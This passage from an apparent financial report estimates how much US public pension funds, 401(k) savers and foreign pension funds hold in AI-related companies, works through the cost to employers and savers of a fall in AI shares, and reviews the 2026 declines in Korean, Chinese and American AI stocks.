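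Other reasonable methods give 20% or more for the same kind of fund. Estimates depend on which businesses count as AI companies, how much the funds disclose, and whether the estimate includes assets other than shares.

### What Equable counted

The basket in Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026*, published in July 2026, has 51 share listings from 50 companies, because Alphabet has two. The companies are the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla), 14 software companies such as Palantir, 14 infrastructure and power companies such as GE Vernova, and 15 makers of chips and other AI equipment, such as TSMC. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’* notes that Equable doesn't define an AI-related company, so in practice the list serves as the definition.

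Some of the choices are debatable. The basket includes Apple, which isn't one of the big data centre builders but is the second-largest holding, at $42.5 billion. Without Apple, Equable's 9% would be about 8%. The method also counts all Alphabet shares as AI, although Alphabet would still own a very profitable search engine if AI disappointed. The total therefore measures the value of the funds' shares in these companies, not how much the funds could lose.

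Most of the data come from Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investors list the American-traded shares they manage. If a fund doesn't file one, Equable projects its exposure from the fund's annual list of shares. *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI* (Ehsan, 2026) breaks the upper estimate into three parts.

| Part of the estimate | Billions of dollars | Basis |
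|---|---|---|
| Shares reported by 24 of the 25 largest funds | 396 | Disclosed |
| Listed shares that funds don't report in detail | 180 | Estimated |
| Private equity and corporate debt | 130 | Estimated |

The first two parts add up to almost exactly the lower estimate, so the upper one presumably adds the third.

The range must cover all state and local funds, although Chief Investment Officer attributes it to the 25 largest. In its table, the ten most exposed funds hold about $300 billion of AI shares. The 25 funds manage 67.6% of all public pension assets, or about $4.3 trillion, which leaves about $1.9 trillion for the other 15. Each of those 15 has less than 10.4% of its assets in AI, so together they hold less than $200 billion of AI shares. That puts the total for all 25 below about $500 billion, which is too little to account for the range.

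Equable's lower estimate is probably too low, even counting only shares. Ehsan reports that the basket made up 35.1% of the shares that funds reported, and shares make up about 46% of public pension assets. If the unreported shares had the same mix, AI shares would be about 16% of all assets, or $1 trillion. That is too high, because Form 13F leaves out shares traded only abroad, where there are fewer AI companies. If a third of the funds' shares were foreign and none of those were tied to AI, the figure would still be about 11%. Equable called its own July figure of 8–10% a likely undercount.

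### Why one fund shows twice as much as another

Among the ten most exposed large funds, the share of assets in AI companies ranges from 18.7% at Colorado's public employees' fund to 10.4% at CalPERS, the Californian fund that is America's largest. CalPERS still has the most money invested in these companies, $65.2 billion compared with Colorado's $14.3 billion.

Some of the difference reflects disclosure more than strategy. Outside managers don't report which of the shares they run belong to which client, so a fund that runs its own shares looks more exposed than one that owns the same companies through outside managers. *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?* (Royal, 2026) quotes Anthony Randazzo, Equable's executive director, complaining that some funds "don't have good regular reporting on where their public equities are".

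Few funds set out to invest in AI, but many follow an index that weights each company by its market value. If a company makes up 5% of such an index and its share price doubles while the others stay the same, it then makes up 9.5% of both the index and the fund, although the fund has bought nothing. Randazzo writes in *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times* that, as a result, most funds own the same few companies in roughly the same proportions.

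Maine's public pension fund, MainePERS, buys the whole market. Its *Holdings and Market Value* shows $264 million of Nvidia shares and $157 million of Microsoft shares in June, a ratio of 1.68. Equable's national figures, $47.3 billion for Nvidia and $28.2 billion for Microsoft, give the same ratio. At least for these two companies, public funds as a group seem to hold shares in the same proportion as the market.

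The funds' returns have also become more alike. Equable Institute calculates that the gap in yearly returns between the 75th- and 25th-percentile funds fell from an average of 8.6 percentage points in 2007–2016 to 4.3 in 2017–2026. AI shares are only part of the reason, because the funds' broader asset mixes have also converged.

### Is Nvidia 0.7% of a pension fund or 2.5%?

Equable's figure of $47.3 billion in Nvidia shares is 0.7% of $6.42 trillion. John (2026) reports in *Nvidia has lost $450 billion since Jensen Huang admitted to an affair* that the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, puts Nvidia at about 2.5% of the average public pension fund. The two figures measure different things, although they have appeared together in news reports, including *Public pensions have $578 billion riding on AI stocks* (John, 2026).

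Reason appears to have based its estimate on Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 index, which was about 6% in November. Shares make up 46% of public pension assets, so a fund whose shares matched the index would have about 2.8% of its assets in Nvidia. The average fund would have a little less, because it also owns foreign shares.

Equable adds up the shares it can find in lists of holdings, so its $47.3 billion figure for Nvidia probably covers only the shares that funds reported. The $6.42 trillion covers every asset of every fund, including Nvidia shares that outside managers hold, so dividing the first figure by the second makes Nvidia look too small. Comparing Nvidia with all the shares on the same lists makes more sense. If the $396 billion of AI shares was 35.1% of those lists, the lists contained about $1.13 trillion of shares, and Nvidia was 4.2% of that. With 46% of a fund in shares,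 Nvidia would be about 1.9% of the whole fund.

At the end of June, CalPERS held 46,071,341 Nvidia shares worth $9.2 billion at $200.09 each, or about 1.5% of its assets. That share is about twice the 0.7%, and it excludes any Nvidia shares that outside managers held for CalPERS.

About 2% is therefore a fair estimate for the average fund in June. The share is probably lower now, because Nvidia's shares ended November nearly a quarter below their June price. Reason's 2.5% is a little high but much closer than 0.7%, which isn't a valid measure of exposure.

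### What counts as AI?

Randazzo reports in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* that the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association, a $94 billion fund, estimated in July this year that between 8% and 19% of its assets, or roughly $7.5–18 billion, were exposed to AI. To make the estimate, its staff sorted the companies in its share and private equity holdings into groups, such as those that sell AI services and those that supply AI infrastructure.

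The fund knew what it held, so poor disclosure can't explain such a wide range. 赵 reports that the staff combined two methods. One worked up from individual investments, and the other worked down from the whole portfolio with help from MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes. The methods can give different results for a company that does some AI work and much else.

Frank Benham and Steve MacLellan of Meketa, a firm that advises pension funds, set out three possible definitions. A narrow one includes only companies that design and make computing equipment. A moderate one adds companies that earn money from the construction boom, such as power generators, makers of grid equipment and data centre developers. A wide one also includes companies that AI could help or harm, such as established businesses whose position depends on how well they adopt AI.

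Suppose a fund has 6% of its money in chip makers, 9% in power companies and data centre developers, and 15% in banks and retailers that AI could transform. Its exposure to AI is 6%, 15% or 30%, depending on the definition. The moderate definition, which gives 15%, is the most useful for judging what happens if customers don't pay enough, because power companies and developers would lose business along with the chip makers. The 30% figure also includes companies that could gain if AI disappointed, such as a bank that AI might otherwise harm.

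According to Benham and MacLellan's *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, about 48% of the MSCI USA index of American shares was linked to AI in April 2026 by the moderate definition, as was about 37% of the MSCI ACWI, an index of shares from around the world. 赵 reports a similar estimate from Goldman Sachs, that chip makers, hyperscalers and other companies involved in AI infrastructure make up about 40% of the S&P 500.

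### No more than the market, but the market is full of AI

Markov Processes International, a financial analysis firm, measured how much more exposure to AI roughly 50 large pension funds had than a normal market portfolio. 赵 reports that this excess exposure averaged close to zero, though a few funds stood out.

An analyst can estimate excess exposure from a fund's returns without seeing a list of its investments. A simple version of the calculation is:

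fund's return = a + b × market return + c × (AI shares' return − market return)

b measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, c is its excess exposure to AI, and a is the average return left over. Suppose the market rises 2% in a month and AI shares rise 5%. A fund with b = 0.6, c = 0 and a = 0 should gain 1.2%. If another fund with the same a and b tends to gain 1.5% in such months, the extra 0.3 points are a tenth of the three-point difference between AI shares and the market, so its c is 0.1.

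A fund with no excess exposure can still lose a lot of money on AI. If AI companies are 37% of the world's shares and a fund keeps half its money in a world index, about 18% of the fund is in AI companies, but its excess exposure is zero. So Markov's result is compatible with Los Angeles County's 8–19%. Thomas Salopek of JPMorgan built four model portfolios resembling those of large institutions, and in recent years all four tended to rise and fall with AI-related investments.

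CalPERS was one of the exceptions. Its excess exposure has been rising for several years, mainly because of its investments in large unlisted companies. But this kind of calculation can miss some private investments because their managers value them only occasionally.

### Bonds, buildings and private companies

A pension fund that checks only its shares will also overlook AI in its other assets. The AI-related percentages in the table come from Benham and MacLellan, and most use their moderate definition. The example fund has 46% of its money in shares, like the average public fund, and 14% in private equity, close to the 14.1% that Equable reports for private capital. Its allocations to other assets are invented.

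| Asset | Share of example fund | AI-related part of that asset | AI as a share of the whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 46% | 37–48% | 17–22% |
| Investment-grade bonds | 21% | 2–4% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Private equity | 14% | 10–25% | 1.4–3.5% |
| Property | 9% | About 10% | 0.9% |
| Infrastructure | 4% | 10–30% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Private credit and other assets | 6% | No estimate | – |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **20–29%** |

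*The low figure for shares assumes that the fund buys them around the world, and the high one that they are all American.*

The result is at least twice Equable's lower estimate. Most of the difference comes from a broader list of companies and from counting all the fund's shares. Its other assets add only three to six percentage points. A fund estimating its possible losses should therefore look first at its shares, even though the private deals are harder to understand.

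The bond figure is low because government debt and mortgage bonds make up most of the broad American bond index. AI companies account for a much larger share of new corporate bonds, so the figure will probably rise as funds replace old bonds. The private equity range covers established funds that buy whole companies. Venture capital funds that began investing recently have more of their money in AI, including stakes in the labs.

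Equable's estimate of $130 billion for private equity and corporate debt looks reasonable beside these figures. Public plans report about $832 billion of private capital, and 10–25% of that is $83–208 billion. None of the 25 largest funds told Equable which AI companies it owned through private equity or private debt. Bloomberg's *Private Markets’ Exposure Rises at Top Pension Funds* (2025) reports that the 20 largest American pension funds had about half a trillion dollars in private markets, and that some had doubled the proportion they held there over a decade.

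A count of listed shares can miss a large gain as well as a large risk. Some of the biggest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic, according to Hornstein in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. But Equable's basket of listed companies couldn't include Anthropic, because the company was still private on 30 June.

The same few companies also appear in most rows of the table. According to 赵, Alphabet has $4 trillion of shares and $130 billion of debt, and its infrastructure connects more than 30 data centres. A pension fund could own Alphabet shares and bonds, part of a building that Alphabet rents and part of a power plant that sells electricity to Alphabet. It could also have lent to the building's developer through a private credit fund, and it could own a stake through a venture fund in Anthropic, which rents Alphabet's computers.

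Each of these investments may be small enough to satisfy the fund's rules, but the rules are based on the assumption that different assets rarely fail together. Suppose a fund has five investments, each with a 10% chance of a bad year. All five would have a bad year together about once in 100,000 years if they were unrelated, but once in ten years if they depended completely on one company. Real investments fall in between, since Alphabet's bondholders and landlords would still be paid in many situations where its shares fell sharply. Benham and MacLellan advise funds to add up what they have at stake with each company across all their assets. Meketa sells this kind of advice, but the reasoning is sound.

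### 401(k) accounts

Americans had $43.4 trillion in retirement savings last year, according to Bloomberg, and state and local plans hold only about a seventh of that. Private-sector workers have about $15 trillion in retirement accounts, according to Palladino. The best-known type is the 401(k), which workers have through an employer. It is a defined-contribution pension, which means it is worth whatever its investments are worth.

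These savers are more exposed than members of public plans because about 70% of 401(k) money is in shares. Reason estimates that a typical saver has 3–5% in Nvidia alone. Nvidia is 6% of the S&P 500, and 70% of that is 4.2%, near the middle of Reason's range. By Meketa's moderate definition, 26–34% of a typical account is in AI-related companies. If the whole $15 trillion is invested like a typical 401(k), about $4–5 trillion of it is in those companies. The same method gives $1.1–1.4 trillion for the shares that state and local plans own. Most of the American pension money at risk is therefore in workers' own accounts, although public plans get more attention because their holdings are easier to find.

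Few of these workers picked AI shares themselves. Mills (2026) explains in *How Nvidia's scandal knocked thousands off your 401(k)* that Nvidia makes up so much of popular index funds that its troubles affect savers who have never bought its shares. Many accounts use target-date funds, which move from shares into bonds as the saver approaches retirement. A 30-year-old with 90% in shares would have about 33–43% in AI-related companies, and a 65-year-old with 40% in shares about 15–19%. Younger workers have more exposure but also more time to recover from a fall.

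In August 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to open 401(k) accounts to private equity, private credit and other private funds. It told regulators to make it easier for employers to offer these funds, but it didn't move anyone's money. American law had not banned the funds outright before the order, but employers mostly avoided them for fear that workers would sue over high fees or investments that are hard to sell. Palladino therefore slightly overstates the change in writing that the $15 trillion is now available to such funds "for the first time in history".

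The sums could still become large. If savers put 5% of the $15 trillion into private funds, those funds would have another $750 billion, nearly as much as the hyperscalers' capex for 2026. Only some of it would go to AI, but if data centres received a tenth, that $75 billion would exceed all the money S&P counted as invested in American data centres in 2025. Workers would then own riskier parts of the financing as well as the AI shares they already have.

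### Pensions outside the United States

Foreign pension savers own many of the same companies, because American technology companies dominate world share indexes. Funds that avoid the United States are also exposed to AI. Three chip makers account for more than a quarter of the main emerging-market share index, according to 赵's report.

A foreign fund's exposure to AI depends mainly on how much it holds in shares and how much of that is in its home market. The table applies Meketa's 37% figure for world shares to some typical kinds of fund. It leaves out home-market shares, bonds and private assets.

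| Kind of fund | Assumed share of fund in world shares | AI-related share of fund |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, large public fund | 30% | 11% |
| Australia, superannuation fund | 30% | 11% |
| Euro area, large Dutch fund | 30% | 11% |
| Switzerland, occupational fund | 20% | 7% |
| Britain, company defined-benefit fund | 15% | 6% |
| Britain, young worker's defined-contribution account | 80% | 30% |

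*The middle column contains round assumptions about how such funds invest, not official statistics.*

Britain has the widest contrast between types of pension. Many of its company defined-benefit funds no longer accept new members and keep most of their money in bonds, so a fall in AI shares would do them little direct harm. Younger workers mostly have defined-contribution accounts, which usually hold far more shares. Their exposure is close to that of an American with a 401(k).

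The Canadian figure is probably too low for the largest funds, because they invest heavily in infrastructure and property. By Meketa's percentages, a fund with a tenth of its money in infrastructure would have another 1–3% in AI. Australian and Swiss funds own many shares in local banks, miners or drug makers, which reduces their AI exposure. Still, Rockenbach (2026) warns in *Riskante Wette der Pensionskassen auf Künstliche Intelligenz* that people in small Swiss towns such as Willisau would lose money through their pension funds if an AI bubble burst in California.

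Some foreign funds have begun to measure the risk. Aware Super, an Australian fund with A$240 billion, finished rebuilding its investment systems in June and can now track AI exposure across the whole fund. Elo, a Finnish pension insurer with €36 billion, uses AI tools to monitor how sensitive its listed investments are to the spread of AI. Each fund must still decide what counts as AI, so funds with identical investments could report very different percentages.

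## Who bears a pension fund's loss, and can funds reduce the risk?

A teacher with a public pension and a programmer with a 401(k) may own the same AI shares through their funds. If those shares fall, the programmer bears the whole loss, because a 401(k) is a defined-contribution account. The teacher's pension is a defined-benefit plan, so the school district must make up most of any loss.

### From falling shares to higher taxes

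When a public plan's investments lose value, its unfunded liability grows, because it still owes the same benefits. Plans recalculate their costs every year and charge employers more when that liability has grown. Randazzo told John that the employers, mostly state agencies, cities and schools, then need more money from taxpayers or have to cut services.

State laws usually protect pensions that workers have already earned, so few retired teachers would see their monthly payment fall. But governments may offer smaller pensions in future or stop raising pensions with the cost of living. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a pension that stays at $30,000 for ten years buys 22% less at the end. Wisconsin adjusts retirees' pensions according to investment results, and its retirees lost some of their earlier increases after the 2008 crash.

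Employers' pension contributions are already at a record 31.83% of payroll in 2026, according to Equable Institute. Yet plans held 85% of the money they needed, their best position since 2009, and *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* (Randall, 2026) puts the remaining gap at $1.13 trillion. *State and local governments report $1.55 trillion in net pension liabilities* (Christensen and Myers, 2026) puts it at $1.55 trillion, probably because governments' published accounts don't yet include the past year's gains. The gap is $17,325 per resident in Illinois but only about $6,000 in California, which has the largest total gap at $242 billion.

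### A 40% fall, worked through

If the AI shares that Equable counted fell by 40%, public plans would lose $231–283 billion, or about 4% of their assets. That would more than cancel the past year's $210 billion improvement in unfunded liabilities, and plans would hold about 82% of what they need instead of 85%. The assumed fall is smaller than Nvidia's 47.5% drop between 6 October and 20 November 2026 because a group of 50 companies rarely falls as far as its worst member.

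A plan that owes $100 million and holds $90 million, with a tenth of its assets in AI shares, would lose $3.6 million in the fall, and its gap would grow from $10 million to $13.6 million. If employers repay the extra $3.6 million over 20 years at 7%, they pay $0.34 million a year, using the repayment formula applied earlier to data centres. Repaying the original gap on the same terms costs about $0.94 million a year, so the employers' bill for past shortfalls rises by 36%. Over the 20 years, they pay $6.8 million to replace the $3.6 million loss because the plan had counted on earning 7% a year on that money.

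The same calculation for the whole country gives $22–27 billion a year, or roughly $65–80 per American. A wider fall would cost far more.

| What falls | Loss | New gap | Extra payment a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares counted by Equable, by 40% | 3.6 | 13.6 | 0.34 |
| All AI-related investments, a fifth of the plan, by 40% | 7.2 | 17.2 | 0.68 |
| All shares by 30% and private equity by 20% | 14.9 | 24.9 | 1.41 |

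*Millions of dollars, for the plan that owes $100 million. The last row assumes 46% of assets in shares and 14% in private equity.*

The last row is plausible. A 40% fall in the shares of AI-related companies, by Meketa's moderate definition of them, would lower a broad share index by 15–19% even if no other share moved. Lipton (2026) warns in *Look beyond funded ratios for hidden pension risks* that governments may have to contribute more in the next downturn if a plan's investments fall together, even when its funding looks healthy.

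Many British company schemes face much less of this risk because they hold mostly bonds. According to Actuarial Post's *A volatile November ends with slight funding deterioration*, the funding of a model British scheme that invests for growth fell only from 92.5% to 92.3% in November 2026, a bad month for American shares. The funding of a scheme that focuses on matching its debts fell slightly more, from 88.7% to 88.4%, so falling shares probably weren't the main cause of the declines.

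### Why the bill arrives years later

Most American public plans spread each year's investment loss over several years, often five, so that contributions don't jump after every bad year. The example plan would count $0.72 million of its $3.6 million loss each year for five years. Leaving out interest, the extra payment would start at about $0.07 million and reach $0.34 million in the fifth year.

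Budget timetables add a further delay. In November 2026, Connecticut published pension valuations for the year to June that will first affect the state's payments in fiscal year 2028, which begins in July 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Connecticut Pension Funds Post Major Gains as Unfunded Liabilities Fall by Billions* (2026). On that timetable, a market fall that lasted until June 2027 would first raise payments in July 2028. With five-year smoothing, the full increase would take effect in July 2032.

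Smoothing helps if shares recover, because new gains cancel the part of the loss that the plan hasn't yet counted. If they don't, smoothing only postpones payment while the gap grows. At 7% a year, an unpaid gap of $3.6 million becomes about $5 million in five years.

Governments may also have to cover a pension fund's losses when they can least afford to. Randazzo points out that a market fall reduces the income and capital gains taxes that pay for contributions. He also warns that if AI succeeds, companies that use it to replace well-paid staff would reduce tax revenue in California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois, which he identifies as the states with the largest pension liabilities. On average, governments have recently paid about 100% of the contributions they owe, but that is easier in good years.

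### CalPERS and Nvidia

CalPERS held 46 million Nvidia shares in June. John calculates that those shares would have been worth about $11 billion at Nvidia's record closing price of $239.24 on 6 October, and $5.8 billion at the 20 November price of $125.53.

That $5.2 billion loss was only about 0.8% of the fund, which had roughly $627 billion in June, based on Chief Investment Officer's table. CalPERS had grown by $80 billion over the year (Ashton, 2026, *CalPERS returns*), so the fall in Nvidia erased about a fifteenth of that gain. By the end of November, the shares had recovered to about $153. CalPERS measures its results from July to June, and its loss on Nvidia from the end of June to the end of November was about $2.2 billion, or a third of 1% of the fund. These loss figures assume that CalPERS kept its shares.

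CalPERS owned about 76.4 million Nvidia shares at the end of 2025. If it had still owned them all in October, its loss by 20 November would have been about $3.4 billion larger. But the filings don't show why its holding shrank, and CalPERS may have moved some of the shares to outside managers instead of selling them.

CalPERS would lose much more if all its AI shares fell. A 40% fall in the $65.2 billion that Equable counted would cost it $26 billion, about 4% of the fund. One good year could have covered even that loss. CalMatters' *CalPERS just had one of its best years in a decade* (2026) reports that the fund earned 14.8% in the year to June, nearly eight percentage points above the 6.9% that American public plans aim for on average. Those extra points were worth over $40 billion. Equable Institute estimates that the average plan earned 9.4%, only 2.5 points above the target, so a 4%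 loss would exceed its extra gain.

### When the saver bears the loss

A fall in share prices reduces a 401(k) balance the same day. The table shows the loss from a 40% fall in AI-related holdings for typical target-date funds and for an older saver who has kept everything in an index fund of American shares.

| Saver | Account | AI-related share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, target-date fund | $30,000 | 33–43% | $4,000–5,200 |
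| Aged 65, target-date fund | $400,000 | 15–19% | $24,000–30,000 |
| Aged 65, all in American shares | $400,000 | 48% | $77,000 |

*The account sizes are invented, and all other investments keep their value.*

The 30-year-old loses a larger part of the account, but the loss equals only six to eight months of contributions at $8,000 a year. New contributions also buy 67% more AI shares for the same money. That helps only if the companies eventually earn enough for their share prices to recover.

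A 65-year-old has little time to save more. Someone who withdraws 4% a year from $400,000 gets $16,000. After the fall, a 4% withdrawal is about $15,000 from the target-date fund but less than $13,000 from the index fund. Retirees who sell shares for living expenses while prices are low also have fewer left to gain from any recovery.

Some people would lose money twice. A private-sector worker in Illinois, for example, could lose part of a 401(k) and later pay higher taxes to cover the shortfall in the state's pension plans.

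### Owning less than the index

A fund can reduce its risk by selling shares. Florida's $233 billion state fund sold $3.4 billion of shares in late October and put the money into bonds and similar investments, according to *Florida's pension sells $3.4B of stocks over AI concentration fears* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its director, Chris Spencer, was worried about AI companies' rising debt and that their revenue might not grow fast enough to justify their share prices. He called the sale "aptly timed" because the S&P 500 fell 3.1% in November. If the shares Florida sold fell by as much, the fund avoided a loss of about $105 million, less than 0.05% of its value. Even if all the shares it sold were AI shares, it kept nearly nine-tenths of the $26.3 billion in AI shares that Equable had counted.

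New York State's fund also sold before prices fell. Between April and June it cut its holdings of Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft by about 4–5% each, according to Chief Investment Officer's *New York State Pension Returns 6.1% in Q1*. A fund might make sales this small just to restore its usual mix of investments after prices had risen, though the article describes the cuts as sharp.

Several foreign funds hold a smaller proportion of American shares than world indexes do. 金融界 summarises an October report by the Financial Times on three of them: Australian Retirement Trust, with about $260 billion, La Caisse of Quebec, with $388 billion, and Britain's People's Pension, with about £45 billion. This doesn't mean the funds are abandoning AI. La Caisse still has more money in American shares than in any other country's, and Australian Retirement Trust doesn't expect a crash like the dot-com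 one. According to its head of investment strategy in The Star's *Australia pensions shift focus from US* (2025), Australian Retirement Trust had already held slightly less than the index in American shares for years.

People's Pension made the clearest change. American shares are 49% of its main fund's share portfolio, down from 53% at the end of 2025 and below their 64% weight in the MSCI ACWI index. Meketa's percentages for American and world shares imply that holding 49% instead of 64% lowers the AI-related part of the portfolio only from about 37% to 32%. A 40% fall in AI shares would reduce the portfolio's value by 13% instead of 15%. The benefit is small because the fund holds less in American banks and drug makers as well as in Nvidia, and some of the foreign shares it buys instead are in chip makers.

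More funds may follow. About a third of 430 institutions surveyed by the consultancy Marsh plan to reduce their American shares over the next year, twice as many as a year earlier. In a survey by Create-Research and the asset manager Amundi, about three-quarters of 167 pension funds had already moved up to 10% of their assets out of the United States. The funds were also worried about American government debt and the Trump administration's policies, so concern about AI doesn't fully explain the moves.

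Selling too early can cost a fund as much as a crash. Bloomberg's index of AI-related shares beat the wider market by 11 percentage points a year over roughly the past two years, 赵 reports. If AI shares beat other shares by 11% a year for five years, they would be 69% ahead, and a 40% fall would only bring them back to about level. A fund that sold at the start would have gained almost nothing by selling, even though it predicted the crash correctly. Seven of Australia's eight biggest industry funds missed some gains when they trimmed shares such as Nvidia and Alphabet just before prices surged, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Australian pension giants trim US tech stakes ahead of market surge*.

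Funds can also turn down new investments. Monte Tarbox, who runs investments for New York City's retirement system, recently rejected a private equity fund because it had too much in AI. He didn't want people to ask later why the system had said yes to everything, according to 赵. But a plan that refused every AI-heavy private fund could miss a gain like the one some plans expected from Anthropic.

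### Paying for protection

A fund that wants to keep its AI shares can buy put options, which give it the right to sell at a fixed price. Suppose it owns $10 billion of AI shares and pays 3% a year, or $300 million, for the right to sell them at 20% below today's price. If the shares fall by 40%, the options save it $2 billion. After seven years without such a fall, the fund would have spent $2.1 billion on the options.

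British schemes managing more than £200 billion told the Financial Times that they had been moving money to other regions or adding protection against a fall in shares, according to Pension Policy International's *UK. Pensions dump US equities over AI fears*. These steps can work for one fund, but they can't protect everyone, because whoever sells the options used for protection takes on the loss. If many funds wanted protection at once, its price would rise.

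Other large investors have bought credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. *Investor concerns about supply constraints dampen AI data boom* (Newell, 2026) treats a surge in this buying as the clearest sign of investors' worry. The swaps suit a fund that owns AI companies' bonds. They hedge shares imperfectly, because Alphabet's shares could halve without the company missing a payment. The swaps' price would probably rise if the shares fell that far, but nobody can know in advance by how much.

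Cacioli (2026), in *Australian Retirement Trust lifts FX exposure as old rules fade*, reports that the fund relies more on foreign currency because bonds may no longer cushion a fall in shares as well as they once did. The Australian dollar has often weakened when world markets fell. If American shares fall 20% while the Australian dollar loses 10% against the American dollar, an Australian fund loses only 11% in its own currency. But a collapse in American technology shares might weaken the American dollar instead. If the American dollar lost 10% against the Australian dollar, the fund would lose 28% on the same fall in shares.

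### Finding out what a fund owns

Measuring the risk is the cheapest step a fund can take. Ohio's School Employees Retirement System, which has over $20 billion, planned a full review of its AI exposure in October, according to a Chinese news report. CalPERS has adopted a "total portfolio approach", which compares every investment directly instead of giving shares, property and private equity separate budgets. Under separate budgets, one team can sell Nvidia shares while another invests in a data centre that uses Nvidia's chips.

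Such reviews go out of date quickly. Tarbox told Bloomberg that almost every fund his system commits money to adds to its AI exposure. A review lets trustees decide whether to accept the risk, but doesn't itself reduce it. Randazzo wants every public fund to audit its AI exposure and publish the result. Publishing would also give cities and schools some warning of how much a fall in AI investments could add to their pension bills.

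### Is there a safer strategy?

Randazzo doubts that plans can avoid the loss itself if AI shares drag markets down for a long time. "There is no obvious countercyclical strategy that pension plans can deploy", he told John. A countercyclical investment gains when most others fall. Plans have little such protection now. Randazzo writes that over the past 25 years, the average plan has cut the share of its money in stable investments from about a third to about a quarter.

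No hedge is both cheap and reliable, but a single plan can still reduce its risk by holding more high-quality bonds and accepting lower returns. Accounting rules discourage this because American public plans usually value the benefits they owe using the return they expect to earn. Suppose the example plan moves money into bonds and lowers its expected return from 7% to 6.75%. If its payments are 12 years away on average, the $100 million it owes becomes about $102.8 million. Its funding gap grows by $2.8 million, more than three-quarters of what it would lose in a 40% fall in AI shares. Trustees then have to ask employers for more money now, even though retirees' benefits haven't changed and the loss the plan is trying to avoid may never happen.

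Governments can also pay down pension shortfalls while markets are high. Connecticut has put an extra $11.5 billion into its pensions over seven years and expects to save nearly $980 million a year from fiscal year 2028, Newsroom America reports. This doesn't require predicting AI share prices, but taxpayers have to provide the money sooner. The plans may also invest some of it in the same AI shares, so a crash could still hurt the state, though its pension debts would be smaller.

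## Did the 2026 falls in AI shares show that revenue was too low?

AI-related shares fell sharply in three countries in 2026. South Korea's main index lost about 44% in 40 days in June and July, and a Chinese technology index lost about 40% between July and October. The American S&P 500 then fell at least 10% from a recent peak. Customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic more in the third quarter than in the second, so the falls didn't follow a drop in AI revenue. Investors may have begun to expect slower growth, but they were also reacting to interest rates, elections and a scandal at Nvidia.

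### How a small change in expectations moves a price

If a company's payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate for ever, its shares are worth:

value = D / (r − g)

D is next year's payment, r is the yearly return investors want and g is the yearly growth rate of the payments. Like the repayment formula, this formula adds up discounted future payments, but here the payments grow and never end.

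| Next year's payment | Return wanted | Expected growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 6% | $250 billion |
| $10 billion | 10% | 5% | $200 billion |
| $10 billion | 11% | 6% | $200 billion |

Slightly slower growth and a slightly higher required return each cut the value by 20%, so no one can tell from the price alone which of them changed. After three years of slower growth, the yearly payment would be less than 3% below the original forecast, which is too small a difference to stand out in the company's accounts. In the earlier example of $1,000 billion of spending, the higher return raises the revenue needed from customers only from $411 billion a year to $425 billion.

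Share prices are even more sensitive to growth forecasts when growth is fast. If investors cut their forecast for profit growth over the next five years from 40% a year to 30%, they expect profit to reach 3.7 times its present level instead of 5.4 times. If they still pay the same multiple of that future profit, the shares fall by 31%, even though investors expect profit to nearly quadruple.

A company's share price also depends on its own profit, which may be a cost to other companies. If competition forced Nvidia to sell its chips for less, its shares would probably fall, but new data centres would need less revenue to repay their cost.

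### South Korea and China

The memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for more than half the value of Korea's KOSPI index. Investors feared that hyperscalers were earning too little from their data centres and would soon order less memory. The crash erased about $2.18 trillion of market value.

The fall must have spread well beyond the two chip makers. If they made up 55% of the index and each lost 60%, the other companies had to lose about a quarter of their value for the index to fall by 44%. Investors were evidently selling Korean shares in general, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how far they had lowered their forecasts for AI.

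The fear about orders proved wrong, at least for the next few months. By October, TrendForce had raised its forecast of cloud companies' 2026 spending, partly because memory prices kept rising. There was more evidence for the fear about returns, since three of the four biggest American builders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

China's STAR 50 index tracks 50 large companies on Shanghai's technology board. Export restrictions and limited demand contributed to its fall. But the index contains many chip companies, while Tencent and Alibaba, which sell AI services to Chinese customers, are listed elsewhere. It is therefore a poor guide to what customers pay for AI, even in China.

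### The American fall, step by step

Most of the Nvidia figures in the table come from John. The 4 November figures come from Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), and the S&P 500's fall on 20 November comes from Troise and Veiga's *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (2026).

| Date | S&P 500 | Nvidia | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record high | Record close of $239.24 | – |
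| 29 October | – | – | Technology results, then heavy losses in AI shares |
| 4 November | Best day in three months | −3.2% | Democratic wins in the midterm elections |
| 5 November | −4.4% | −9.3% | Worries about borrowing costs and limits on building |
| 12 November | – | – | Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 20 November | −3.7%, entering a correction | −14%, to $125.53 | Sell-off in AI shares |
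| 23 November | – | +31% | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
| 1 December | +0.8% | +2.7% | Recovery in AI shares |
| 4 December | −1.5%, to 7,297 | Steep fall | Reports about Nvidia's accounts and OpenAI's revenue |

The recovery was short. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported the S&P 500 at 7,404 on 1 December, but by the close on 4 December the index was about 0.6% below its end-of-November level.

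### How much was about Huang?

Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. Nvidia's chair said the board "does not intend" to bring him back, but it reinstated him days later (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump had pressed for his return (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Congress is still investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.

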